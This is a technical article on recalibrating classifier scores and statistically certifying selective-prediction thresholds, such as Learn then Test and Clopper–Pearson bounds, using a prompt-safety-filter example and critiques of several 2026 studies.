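A better ranking could do far more. A perfect one would put all 712 safe prompts ahead of all 288 unsafe ones. The system could then allow every safe prompt and go on adding unsafe ones until they made up a share α of the total, which gives

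coverage = share of safe prompts / (1 − α)

as long as this is no more than 1.

| Limit on unsafe share | Best coverage with the example's score | Coverage with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 71.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 74.9% |
| 10% | 70% | 79.1% |

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function closes none of this gap. A better classifier might close some of it, but probably not all, because some prompts are so ambiguous that careful annotators would disagree on the label.

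### Maps that merge or reorder cases

Isotonic regression is increasing but not strictly increasing, so it merges some scores, which can reduce coverage. Suppose that, by chance, only 4 of the 200 development prompts at 0.05 had been unsafe instead of 16. Their observed share would be 2%, below the 3% at 0.01, and isotonic regression would pool both levels at 2.7%. No threshold could then allow the 400 prompts at 0.01 without also allowing the 200 at 0.05. If the true shares were still 3% and 8%, the pooled group would be 4.7% unsafe, and an operator with a 4% limit would lose the 40% coverage that the raw score allowed. Merging can only remove operating points. In the worst cases in Shen's experiments, isotonic regression merged all of a model's confidence levels into one, so the only options were to accept every answer or none.

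Platt scaling can also fit a function that is not increasing. If a score is no better than chance on the development set, the fitted slope may be zero, which gives every case the same probability, or negative, which reverses the ranking.

Fitting separate maps for different groups of cases can improve the order. Suppose the prompts in the two lowest levels of the example are half in English and half in other languages, and the classifier works better in English:

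| Raw score | Language | Prompts | Unsafe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | English | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.01 | Other | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.05 | English | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.05 | Other | 100 | 14 | 14% |

One map for all prompts gives the 400 prompts at 0.01 a probability of 3%, so no prompts meet a 1% limit. A separate map for each language gives the 200 English prompts at 0.01 a probability of 1%, so the system can allow them and reach 20% coverage. English prompts with a raw score of 0.05 also rank as safer than non-English prompts with a score of 0.01. At a 3% limit, coverage rises from 40% to 50%, because the system can allow 500 prompts, of which 14 are unsafe. The gain comes from using the prompt's language, which the raw score did not account for. The operator could get the same result without recalibrating by setting a separate raw threshold for each language.

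A subtler exception arises when the system selects cases by confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of p, but its bias term b can change the order of confidence. Suppose two prompts have unsafe probabilities of 0.80 and 0.25. Their confidences are 0.80 for "unsafe" and 0.75 for "safe". Subtracting 1 from both log-odds changes the probabilities to about 0.60 and 0.11, so the confidences become 0.60 and 0.89, and the second prompt now ranks above the first. Temperature scaling, which Hu used in the Safety-Flag tests, can't change the order of confidence because it multiplies all log-odds by the same positive factor without shifting them.

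The effect can be large. Suppose the example system decides only the prompts whose confidence is above some threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. On the raw scores, the most confident prompts are the 600 scored 0.01 or 0.99, which all have a confidence of 0.99. The system gets 32 of them (5.3%) wrong, and adding less confident prompts only raises the error rate, so it can decide nothing under a 5% limit. The Platt map fitted in the previous section lowers the confidence of the prompts scored 0.99 to 0.88, while those scored 0.01 and 0.05 get confidences of 0.97 and 0.93. The system can now decide the 600 prompts scored 0.01 or 0.05 with 28 errors (4.7%), which raises coverage from zero to 60%.

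Here too, recalibration isn't strictly necessary. An operator can apply the same rule with separate raw thresholds for allowing and blocking, by allowing prompts that score up to 0.05, blocking none automatically and referring the rest. Two thresholds on the raw score can reproduce any selection that a Platt map with a positive slope makes possible. The calibrated probability provides a quick way to find a good pair of thresholds.

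### Two tests on real data

Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) checked the invariance directly in *VERDICT*. In their system for business documents, one model extracts a value for each field, such as a name or a date, and a second model locates that value on the page. A small neural network then estimates separate probabilities that the value and the location are right. For documents unlike those used in training, they fitted a temperature on 100 labelled fields. ECE fell in all eight settings, by between 0.004 and 0.159, but remained as high as 0.354 in one. Of the 400 table cells they compared, 399 were identical before and after temperature scaling, and they don't explain the exception.

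They describe coverage as unchanged "at a fixed threshold", which is true only if the threshold moves with the scores. They also point out that anyone who can label 100 fields could use those labels to adjust the threshold and reach the same operating point without fitting a temperature.

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict the invariance. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) studied when a simple decision tree can replace a slower model, a forest of 1,500 trees. A classifier called the gate estimates, for each input, the probability that the replacement is "safe", meaning that it adds no more than a set tolerance to the prediction error. The system uses the decision tree when this probability reaches a threshold. For each of 35 datasets, they picked the threshold that gave the most coverage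 while keeping a statistical upper bound on the share of unsafe replacements within 20%. They computed this bound on about 300 held-out cases.

Uddin and colleagues recalibrated the gate's already Platt-scaled scores in three ways. The table gives averages over the 35 datasets.

| Tolerance | ECE before | ECE after beta calibration | Coverage before | Coverage after beta | Coverage after temperature | Coverage after isotonic |
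|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.066 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 21.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.184 | 0.060 | 44.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.141 | 0.052 | 66.1% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 62.2% |

Beta calibration cut ECE roughly threefold, but coverage never rose and sometimes fell. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the gate was slightly overconfident about borderline inputs, and that recalibration excluded them by lowering their scores. This can't explain the drop, because they chose a new threshold after each recalibration. Their threshold search depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing map would have led to the same set of inputs.

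Some of the maps must therefore have merged or reordered cases. Merging is the obvious explanation for isotonic regression, which lost the most coverage at every tolerance. For the other two methods, the most likely cause is a flat or negative slope in a few datasets. The gate's median AUROC was only 0.58 at a tolerance of 1.0, so it was probably close to chance on some datasets. Uddin and colleagues also describe their temperature scaling as "logistic recalibration", which doesn't force the slope to be positive. One or two failures would be enough, since an average loss of 2.5 percentage points over 35 datasets equals a loss of 87.5 points in one. The appendix on recalibration doesn't list the slopes, so this is an inference. At a tolerance of 0.5, beta calibration and temperature scaling left both coverage and the share of unsafe replacements unchanged to three decimals, as the invariance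 predicts.

The same argument also undercuts their claim that recalibration makes the threshold more stable by keeping it away from extreme values. A threshold of 0.95 on one scale can accept exactly the same cases as a threshold of 0.80 on another, in which case the sampling error is the same. Their broader conclusion is well supported, though. At a tolerance of 1.0, 74% of replacements were safe, but the gate allowed only about 45%, and a threefold cut in ECE did not narrow the difference. Part of the difference comes from the safety margin in the statistical bound, and most of the rest comes from the gate ranking inputs only slightly better than chance.

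### Whether good calibration and good deferral conflict

Some researchers go further and argue that calibration works against deferral, the practice of referring doubtful cases to a person. Maganti (2026) makes this argument in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* about software that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. He says a low ECE requires errors to be spread proportionally across confidence levels, while deferral needs them concentrated where the model is uncertain, and that no model can do both "except in trivial cases".

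The argument misreads ECE, which requires only that the error rate at each confidence level match the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.99, that means 1% errors, and at 0.60 it means 40%, so a calibrated model with varied confidence has its errors concentrated at the low end. Consider two models that each decide 1,000 cases and get 49 wrong:

- The first has a confidence of 0.99 on 900 cases, with 9 errors, and 0.60 on the other 100, with 40 errors. Its ECE is zero. Referring the 100 doubtful cases removes 40 of the 49 errors and leaves a selective risk of 1% at 90% coverage.
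- The second has a confidence of 0.951 on every case. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence gives no hint of which cases to refer.

A calibrated model's deferral can be excellent or useless, so ECE doesn't distinguish the two models. The first model's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 for most cases, a property usually called sharpness, which the second model lacks.

Maganti's measurements fit this account better than his. He compared two ways of estimating uncertainty. One runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and the other runs it on six flipped or rotated copies of the image and measures how much the outputs vary. Both had an ECE of 0.035, but the AUROC for telling wrong pixels from right ones was 0.72 with random switching and 0.88 with flips and rotations. When each method referred the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in every image, the error rate on the rest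 fell from 6.6% to 3.8% with random switching, and from 6.4% to 1.3% with flips and rotations. The better method combined a low ECE with good deferral, which shouldn't happen if the two conflict.

He also found that temperature scaling didn't improve deferral. This was bound to happen, because two of his three deferral rules use only the uncertainty estimate, which the temperature does not affect. Temperature scaling also raised ECE slightly, to 0.043 and 0.039, but the scores had little miscalibration to correct. These results support the more modest conclusion that ECE is a poor guide to deferral, and his advice to report both kinds of measure is sound.

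### Calibration methods that improve the ranking

People who favour calibration can reply that this argument applies only to methods that remap a single finished score. Many methods called calibration use additional information or retrain the model, which can change the ranking.

The VERDICT experiments used similar numbers of labels for temperature scaling and for retraining. A temperature fitted on 100 fields from a new type of document couldn't change the AUROC. When Harikrishnan and colleagues instead used about 120 labelled fields to retrain the network that turns many features into a probability, the AUROC for the location improved on two datasets, reaching 0.905 on the first (up from 0.641) and 0.829 on the second (up from 0.675). But retraining, unlike a temperature, can also lower the AUROC. On the second dataset, the AUROC for the extracted value fell from 0.841 to 0.745.

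New features can also improve the ranking while making calibration worse. On familiar documents, before the locating model was fine-tuned, a network that used only that model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.730 for the extracted value and an ECE of 0.008. Adding the model's internal activations and a comparison with the text on the page raised the AUROC to 0.914 but also raised the ECE to 0.039. Harikrishnan and colleagues choose among versions of their system by ranking and correct the calibration afterwards, because a simple map can reduce ECE but can't improve AUROC.

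Their results also show that coverage depends on the locating model's accuracy as well as its ranking. Fine-tuning the model raised the share of correct locations on familiar documents from 42% to 85%. The AUROC for the location fell from 0.918 to 0.867, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to spot. Yet at a confidence threshold of 0.80, coverage rose from 29% to 77%, and accuracy on the accepted fields rose from 88% to 94%. On an unfamiliar dataset, the original model's location probabilities had an excellent AUROC (0.980) and ECE (0.006), but the system accepted only about 1% of the fields because the model had found the right place for only 1.9% of them.

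Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, report similar gains from combining signals. Their system, UniCR, uses token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, retrieved documents and checks such as software tests to estimate whether an answer is correct. They report an ECE 18% to 35% lower than with temperature scaling. Compared with simple thresholds on the model's own probabilities, UniCR reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 12% to 25% on question answering and 9% to 18% on programming. These numbers deserve less weight than the VERDICT results because the paper gives only ranges and most of its author e-mail addresses are placeholders.

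Training can improve calibration and ranking together because a common training target, the Brier score, rewards both. For a score with a few distinct levels, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = Σ share × (stated − observed)² + Σ share × observed × (1 − observed)

"Share" is the fraction of cases at each level, and "stated" and "observed" are the stated probability and observed frequency at that level. For the 1,000 prompts, the first part is 0.012 and the second is 0.084. Exact recalibration removes the first part but does not change the second, which falls only if the score sorts the prompts into groups that are more uniformly safe or unsafe. Training a model to lower the whole sum can reduce either part.

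Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested this kind of training on models that state a confidence with each answer. One existing method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning with the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained this way learns only from the confidences it tries. Before training, each of the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of its answers, so the models had few chances to learn when low confidence is right.

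Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and an automatic checker marks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own mark. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a correct answer gets 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2.
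3. The training set takes equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that low and middling confidences are as common as high ones.
4. The model learns the target confidence for all the answers, but learns to imitate the reasoning only of the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues added this stage to five reinforcement learning methods and measured how many mathematics questions each model could answer within a certified error limit of 10%.

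| Method | AUROC without CalibSFT | AUROC with it | ECE without | ECE with | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.863 | 14.5% | 8.6% | 31.4% | 62.6% |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 | 0.870 | 16.9% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 66.1% |
| CoCA | 0.807 | 0.856 | 20.0% | 18.5% | 0% | 52.3% |
| DCPO | 0.782 | 0.851 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| C3RL | 0.684 | 0.797 | 28.1% | 14.4% | 0% | 49.2% |

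The extra stage roughly doubled coverage for RLCR, but comparing the methods suggests that the lower ECE wasn't the reason. CoCA's ECE hardly changed, yet its coverage rose from zero to 52%. Without the extra stage, DCPO had the lowest ECE of the five methods but could answer almost nothing within the limit. The extra stage also increased the number of distinct confidence values RLCR used from 16 to about 87 per benchmark on average, which allowed more choices of threshold. RLCR's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which would have helped a little.

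AUROC doesn't fully explain coverage either. C3RL with the extra stage covered more questions than RLCR without it, despite a lower AUROC. One reason is that Wang and colleagues averaged the AUROC over eight benchmarks but set a single threshold for all the questions. Coverage therefore also depends on whether the model is less confident on the harder benchmarks, which an average of separate AUROCs doesn't measure. CalibSFT improved this too, raising the correlation between a benchmark's average confidence and its accuracy from 0.77 to 0.96 for RLCR. Better calibration between groups of questions improves the ranking when one threshold applies to all of them, as the separate maps for English and other languages did.

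Calibration training doesn't always improve ranking outside the area it covers. After training on mathematics, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on general reasoning questions from 46.9% to 25.5% but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR did improve both measures on these questions, and raised coverage at a 20% limit from zero to 20%. A perfect ranking would have reached 54.5% coverage at that limit. On the mathematics questions at the 10% limit, a perfect ranking would have reached 82%, while the best of the ten models reached 66%.

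## The case for certifying the threshold on separate labelled data

A better ranking gives the operator better thresholds to choose from, but the operator still has to choose one using a sample of labelled examples. In the 1,000-prompt example, 28 of the 600 lowest-scoring prompts are unsafe, which is within a 5% limit, but another 600 from the same traffic might easily contain 35, which would exceed it. People who favour certification therefore treat "at most 5% of allowed prompts are unsafe" as a claim to test. They use a threshold only if the labelled data contains so few unsafe prompts that such a result would be unlikely if the true share were above 5%.

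The test doesn't need a calibrated score. The score only determines which prompts a threshold lets through, and the test counts the unsafe ones among them. According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), such methods control risk "regardless of the quality of the initial model fit". A poor score reduces coverage because few thresholds pass the test, but the probability of a false certificate stays within the limit the operator accepted.

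### Testing a single threshold

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold before seeing any certification labels. It lets through N of the certification prompts, of which K are unsafe. If the prompts are independent draws from the traffic that the system will face, K has a binomial distribution with N trials and an unknown probability R, the true unsafe share. The test computes how likely K or fewer unsafe prompts would be if R were exactly α:

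p-value = Σ_{k=0}^{K} C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of N. The threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ. If R were above α, seeing so few unsafe prompts would be even less likely than at R = α. A threshold that breaks the limit therefore passes with probability at most δ.

The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound expresses the same test as an upper bound on R. It is the unsafe share at which K or fewer unsafe prompts would have a probability of exactly δ:

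upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; K + 1, N − K)

BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistics software provides. The bound is at most α exactly when the p-value is at most δ.

Suppose the 1,000 example prompts are the certification set, the limit on the unsafe share of allowed prompts is 5%, δ = 0.05, and all five thresholds were fixed beforehand. The threshold at 0.01 allows 400 prompts, of which 12 are unsafe. If the true share were 5%, we would expect 20 unsafe prompts, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be 0.036. The upper bound on the share is about 4.8%, so the threshold passes, but it would have failed with 13 unsafe prompts.

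The threshold at 0.05 allows 600 prompts, of which 28 are unsafe. If the true unsafe share were 5%, 28 or fewer of the 600 would be unsafe about 40% of the time. The upper bound on the true share is about 6.3%, so this threshold fails. It would have passed with at most 20 unsafe prompts, or 3.3%.

Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative to the Clopper–Pearson bound, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) to the observed rate. For 12 unsafe prompts in 400, this gives 3.0% + 6.1% = 9.1%, nearly twice the Clopper–Pearson bound. Hoeffding's bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it ignores the low variance of rare errors.

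*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, an audit published in June 2026, compared Hoeffding's bound with the Clopper–Pearson bound on simulated detectors with 200 certification cases each. Hoeffding's bound certified no coverage in eight of nine combinations of error rate and limit. In one of those eight, where 10% of all cases were errors and the limit was also 10%, the Clopper–Pearson bound certified 54.5% coverage on average.

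### Learn then Test: start strict and stop at the first failure

Operators usually want the most lenient threshold that meets the limit, which means testing several. Each extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues addressed this in *Learn then Test* (2021), whose main idea is to treat risk control as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. One version of the method tests the thresholds in a fixed order:

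1. Before looking at the certification labels, the operator chooses α and δ and lists the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
2. The operator tests the strictest threshold at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, the operator tests the next one, again at the full level δ.
4. At the first failure, the operator stops and uses the last threshold that passed. If the first threshold fails, none is certified, and the system blocks or refers everything.

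In the example, the 0.01 threshold passes and the 0.05 threshold fails, so testing stops. The certified coverage is 40%, compared with 60% for an operator who relies on the observed rate.

δ needs no adjustment for the number of tests. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power grids, gives a short proof. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true risk is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, because a failure ends the testing. The chance of that threshold passing is at most δ. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is important because each threshold accepts all the cases that the stricter ones accept.

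The main alternative is a union bound, also called a Bonferroni correction, which tests every candidate at level δ divided by the number of candidates. With five candidates, each test in the example has a level of 0.01. The chance that any bad threshold passes is at most the sum of these levels, which is δ. The operator can therefore look at all the results and choose any threshold that passed, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains for a similar problem in data privacy.

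| Rule | Coverage at a 5% limit | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate within the limit | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed order, δ = 0.05 | 40% | 70% |
| Union bound over five thresholds, δ = 0.05 | None | 70% |

At a 5% limit on the unsafe share, the correction leaves the operator with no certified threshold, because the lowest p-value, 0.036, is too high to pass the stricter test. At a 10% limit, the correction does not change the result. The 700 prompts with scores up to 0.30 contain 48 unsafe ones, compared with the 70 expected if the true share were 10%, and this difference is large enough to pass the stricter test.

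Neither the fixed order nor the union bound is always better. The fixed order works well when the thresholds most likely to pass come first. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a review, stresses that the operator must choose the order without using the certification data. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), which covers rules for when a language model should answer, the union bound approved no rule in any of 300 test runs. Of two orders chosen in advance, one approved a rule in 23 runs and the other in 22.

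The opposite happened in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a study of software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest threshold suppressed no alarms, so there was nothing to test and the fixed order stopped at its first step. An early version of the system that used this order certified nothing in 45 attempts. With a correction for testing 59 thresholds instead, at least one threshold passed in 17 runs.

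The strictest thresholds often accept so few cases that they would fail the test even with no errors. Messoudi and Mansar leave such thresholds out of the sequence, based on the number of accepted cases and not on their labels. *I-CALM* (2026) runs the fixed order from several starting points chosen in advance and divides δ among them. This requires a smaller correction than a full union bound when there are many candidates but few starting points. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches by repeatedly halving the list of candidates, so a list of 1,000 needs a correction for only about ten tests.

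### Why the direction of the scan matters

Uddin and colleagues, whose gate decides when a simple model can replace a slower one, search in the other direction, starting at the most lenient threshold and tightening it step by step until the Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit. They say this needs no correction for multiple tests, citing the fixed-order argument.

That argument doesn't apply, because the algorithm stops at the first pass, not the first failure. When a bad threshold fails, the algorithm tests the next one, which may also be bad and may pass by luck. Suppose five thresholds all have a true risk just above the limit, and each accepts far more cases than the next stricter one, so the tests are almost independent. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes and the algorithm returns a bad threshold is about 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the algorithm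 instead tested from strict to lenient and stopped at the first failure, the strictest of the five would have to pass before any other could be tested, so the chance would stay within 5%.

In the running example, scans from both directions return the threshold at 0.01, but a small change in the data would make their results differ. If 13 of the 400 lowest-scoring prompts and 7 of the next 200 were unsafe, the threshold at 0.01 would fail with a p-value of 0.061. The threshold at 0.05 would pass, with 20 unsafe prompts in 600 and a p-value of 0.032. A scan from the strict end would then certify nothing, while a scan from the lenient end would return the threshold at 0.05, with 60% coverage. That threshold may well be good, but the fixed-order proof doesn't cover it.

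Brom and Weigang analysed this situation in December 2026. Their "ascending" scan examines every candidate and keeps the most lenient one that passes, so it returns the same threshold as Uddin and colleagues' algorithm. They prove that, when the scan uses Clopper–Pearson bounds,

chance of returning a bad threshold ≤ δ + chance that the two scans disagree

The scans agree only if the thresholds that pass form an unbroken run from the strict end. In Brom and Weigang's simulations, the scans disagreed in 0% to 60% of the certification samples across 24 combinations of model, accuracy target and sample size. Adding this disagreement rate to δ = 0.05 means the proven bound can be as weak as 65%.

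The rule did much better in practice than this bound suggests. With Clopper–Pearson bounds, the ascending scan stayed within the permitted 5% in all 24 combinations. Lenient thresholds are often far above the limit and almost never pass, so only the few near the limit matter. But in three combinations, the scans' disagreement came with a large jump in coverage, and the returned threshold fell short of the promised accuracy in 17% to 98% of the samples where the scans disagreed. Uddin and colleagues' rule is therefore a reasonable heuristic, but their claim that it needs no correction is wrong. An operator can run both scans on the same certification data and use the stricter result if they disagree.

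Uddin and colleagues' proof also contains a smaller mistake. They say that the safety labels are still exchangeable (equally likely in any order) once the scores are known, which is false for any useful gate because high-scoring inputs are more likely to be safe. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows how to test a threshold taken from the certification scores. The operator fixes a rank in advance, say the 401st-highest score, and uses the score at that rank as the threshold. Given only that score, the 400 cases with higher scores behave like independent draws from the accepted group, so the binomial test is exact. This justifies testing one rank fixed in advance, but not trying every rank and keeping the most lenient one that passes.

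In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use the correct rule for one threshold but have the same problem with two. Their system uses a language model to judge whether answers are correct. The model judges from memory if its confidence is high enough, searches the web if it isn't, and abstains if its confidence is still too low. For the version without web search, they accept a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. For the full system, they try all pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the most coverage. Their proof covers only a pair fixed in advance, so choosing a pair this way needs a correction, and they report a more conservative variant that includes one. A safety filter needs the same correction if its separate thresholds for allowing and blocking are chosen this way.

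### Recalibrating on the certification labels

Labels are expensive, so an operator may want to use the same set to recalibrate the scores and certify the threshold. Whether this is valid depends on the recalibration map. Shen does this with Platt scaling and points out that the raw scores determine the accepted groups before anyone looks at a label. A strictly increasing map doesn't change those groups, so the certificate is as valid as it would be on the raw scores. Platt scaling is strictly increasing only if the fitted slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and dataset.

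Isotonic regression uses the labels to decide which scores to merge, and so which thresholds remain available. Its lowest group is always the run of lowest-scoring cases with the smallest observed error rate. Testing this group once at level δ is not enough, because the method has already compared every possible cut-off on the same labels and picked the one with the lowest error rate. A union bound that divides δ by the number of merged levels is also not enough, because merging may leave far fewer levels than the cut-offs compared.

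The operator can fix this either by fitting the isotonic map on separate development data or by correcting for every threshold on the raw score. The second option works because each isotonic threshold accepts the same cases as some threshold on the raw score.

Platt scaling can also invalidate the certificate. In Shen's setting, the map applies directly to the confidence that the system uses to select cases. A filter that both allows and blocks may instead rank cases by the larger of p and 1 − p, and the Platt bias term can change that ranking, as the previous section showed. The labels then affect which cases are accepted together, which is also why the certificate fails with isotonic regression. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it has no bias term.

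### What δ does and does not promise

Setting δ = 0.05 means that if many operators each drew their own certification set and ran the procedure, at most 5% of them would end up with a threshold that breaks the limit. Operators who got no certificate count as successes, so among those who did get a threshold, the share with one that breaks the limit can exceed 5%.

A test that passes at most 5% of bad classifiers can still issue mostly false certificates. Suppose a company tests 100 classifiers, and for 90 of them no threshold meets the risk limit. If 5% of these pass by luck, the test issues 4.5 false certificates on average. The other ten have a good threshold, but the test is strict and certifies only three. On average, 4.5 of the 7.5 certificates, or 60%, are therefore false, even though the test stayed within its 5% error limit. A certificate for a classifier that seemed unlikely to qualify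 deserves more suspicion than one for a strong classifier.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If an engineer retrains a failed classifier and tests it again on the same certification set, the 5% chance of a false certificate applies to each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 50%. The operator can divide δ among a planned number of attempts or collect new labels each time. If the engineer reuses the same labels after seeing which cases failed, they may also tune the classifier to those cases, which invalidates even the individual tests.

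Some methods instead guarantee a limit on the average risk. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines two such averages. "Marginal deployment risk" is the expected loss per incoming case, counting cases the system declines as zero. For a safety filter, this is the share of all prompts that are both unsafe and allowed. "Selective deployment risk" is the expected average loss among the cases the system accepts in a batch, which is closer to selective risk. The paper's method controls either one without testing a grid of thresholds, and also handles losses that are not simply right or wrong, such as the cost of pursuing a useless drug candidate.

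Both averages run over the random draw of the certification data as well as over future cases. Suppose half of all certification sets lead to a threshold with a 2% error rate and the other half to one with 8%, at the same coverage. The average is 5%, so a 5% limit on average risk holds, although half of the operators are well above it. A certificate with δ = 0.05 rules this out. However, it allows 95% of operators to have an error rate of 5% and the other 5% to have one of 40%, which averages 6.75% and would violate the limit on average risk. The certificate is usually more relevant for a hospital or company that will install one filter and keep it. A limit on the average makes more sense for an organisation that recalibrates often and cares about its total losses.

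The threshold must be chosen carefully even when the aim is to control only the average risk. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined an earlier method that picks the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is below the limit by a small margin. They constructed an exact counterexample in which the average risk exceeds the limit even though all the data come from the same source. The observed error rate can rise and fall as the threshold relaxes, so the most lenient threshold that looks acceptable may look that way only because of a lucky run of correct answers. Their method first certifies a safe starting threshold on separate data and then relaxes it by a limited number of cases.

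### How often uncertified thresholds break their limits

Three studies from 2026 compared certified thresholds with simpler, common rules. In simulations for the June audit, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* chose the highest-coverage threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit. With 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit, the error rate on test data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

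The audit also used real scores from detectors of abnormal machine sounds and AI-generated images, with random splits into certification and test data. The uncertified rule exceeded its limit in 20% to 68% of the splits for sounds and 34% to 52% for images. The certified rules did so in at most 2%, although δ = 0.10 would have permitted 10%. The margin was large partly because the audit used a union bound over every certification score, which is a very cautious correction.

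Messoudi and Mansar ran the broadest comparison on safety tasks in October 2026. They tested 47 pairs of model and dataset, covering content moderation, prompt injection, the actions of AI agents and document filtering. For each pair, they set six limits, from 5% to 50%, on the share of harmful content among allowed inputs (or of relevant documents among discarded ones), giving 282 cases in all. They compared three rules for setting the threshold. The naive rule set it equal to the limit, as if the scores were calibrated. The empirical rule set it to the most useful value whose observed error rate on the certification data was within the limit. The third rule, Learn then Test, tested candidate thresholds taken from separate data in a fixed order, with δ = 0.10.

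| Rule | Cases with a measurable test risk | Limit exceeded | Average excess (percentage points) | Largest excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule chooses a threshold where the measured risk is close to the limit, so on new data the risk exceeds the limit about half the time, though usually not by much. The naive rule exceeded the limit less often but sometimes by far more, because an uncalibrated score need not match the true risk. In the worst case, with a 5% limit, 78% of the prompts it allowed were harmful.

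The naive rule exceeded the 5% limit in 23 of 34 cases and the empirical rule in 19 of 23. Learn then Test never exceeded it, which is reassuring, but it had only ten cases because it often issued no certificate at this limit.

The 7.8% is the share of bad results among the 153 thresholds with a measurable risk. The 12 exceedances are 4.3% of all 282 cases, which is the fairer figure to compare with δ = 10%, because δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all cases. The comparison is still rough. The test sets had only 250 to 1,050 examples, so a threshold that truly meets its limit can exceed it in the test by chance, and the 282 cases share models and data.

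Certification can also increase coverage. On WildGuardMix, with a 5% limit and scores from Jev, the commercial decision model, the naive rule let through 37.6% of the harmless prompts, and none of the test prompts it allowed were harmful. Learn then Test let through 77.8% of the harmless prompts, and 4.4% of the prompts it allowed were harmful. As in the running example, setting the cut-off equal to the limit blocked more prompts than the limit required.

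Brom and Weigang avoided the noise of small test sets by treating a set of labelled items, usually 2,000, as the whole population. They drew thousands of certification samples from it, chose a threshold on each, and computed that threshold's exact accuracy on the full set. Most of the items were requests to a digital assistant, and the models had to pick the right intent from a list. The study covered 190 evaluations with Jev and the open model Laya, and allowed a violation rate of 5%.

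It compared three rules. The first, the point rule, used the most lenient threshold whose observed accuracy reached the target. The second was Learn then Test. The third was an ascending scan with a bound slightly more generous than Clopper–Pearson, because it adds one imaginary correct answer to the count. In the table, a promise counts as kept if the whole 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is at or below 5%.

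| Model | Rule | Promise kept | Average violation rate | Decisions per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Point | 5 of 18 | 29.0% | 659 |
| Jev | Ascending scan | 18 of 18 | 1.5% | 494 |
| Jev | Learn then Test | 18 of 18 | 1.2% | 478 |
| Laya, as released | Point | 5 of 82 | 47.7% | 277 |
| Laya, as released | Ascending scan | 78 of 82 | 2.7% | 162 |
| Laya, as released | Learn then Test | 82 of 82 | 1.0% | 89 |
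| Laya, fine-tuned | Point | 32 of 90 | 32.1% | 737 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Ascending scan | 87 of 90 | 2.4% | 686 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Learn then Test | 90 of 90 | 1.7% | 652 |

The point rule clearly failed to meet its guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test met it in all of them. The ascending scan clearly failed only once, with a violation rate of 5.5%, and six more evaluations were inconclusive. Almost all of the difference between the ascending scan and Learn then Test came from the direction of the scan. In the 24 combinations where Brom and Weigang separated the effect of scan direction from that of the bound, the more permissive bound alone added at most three decisions per 1,000 items.

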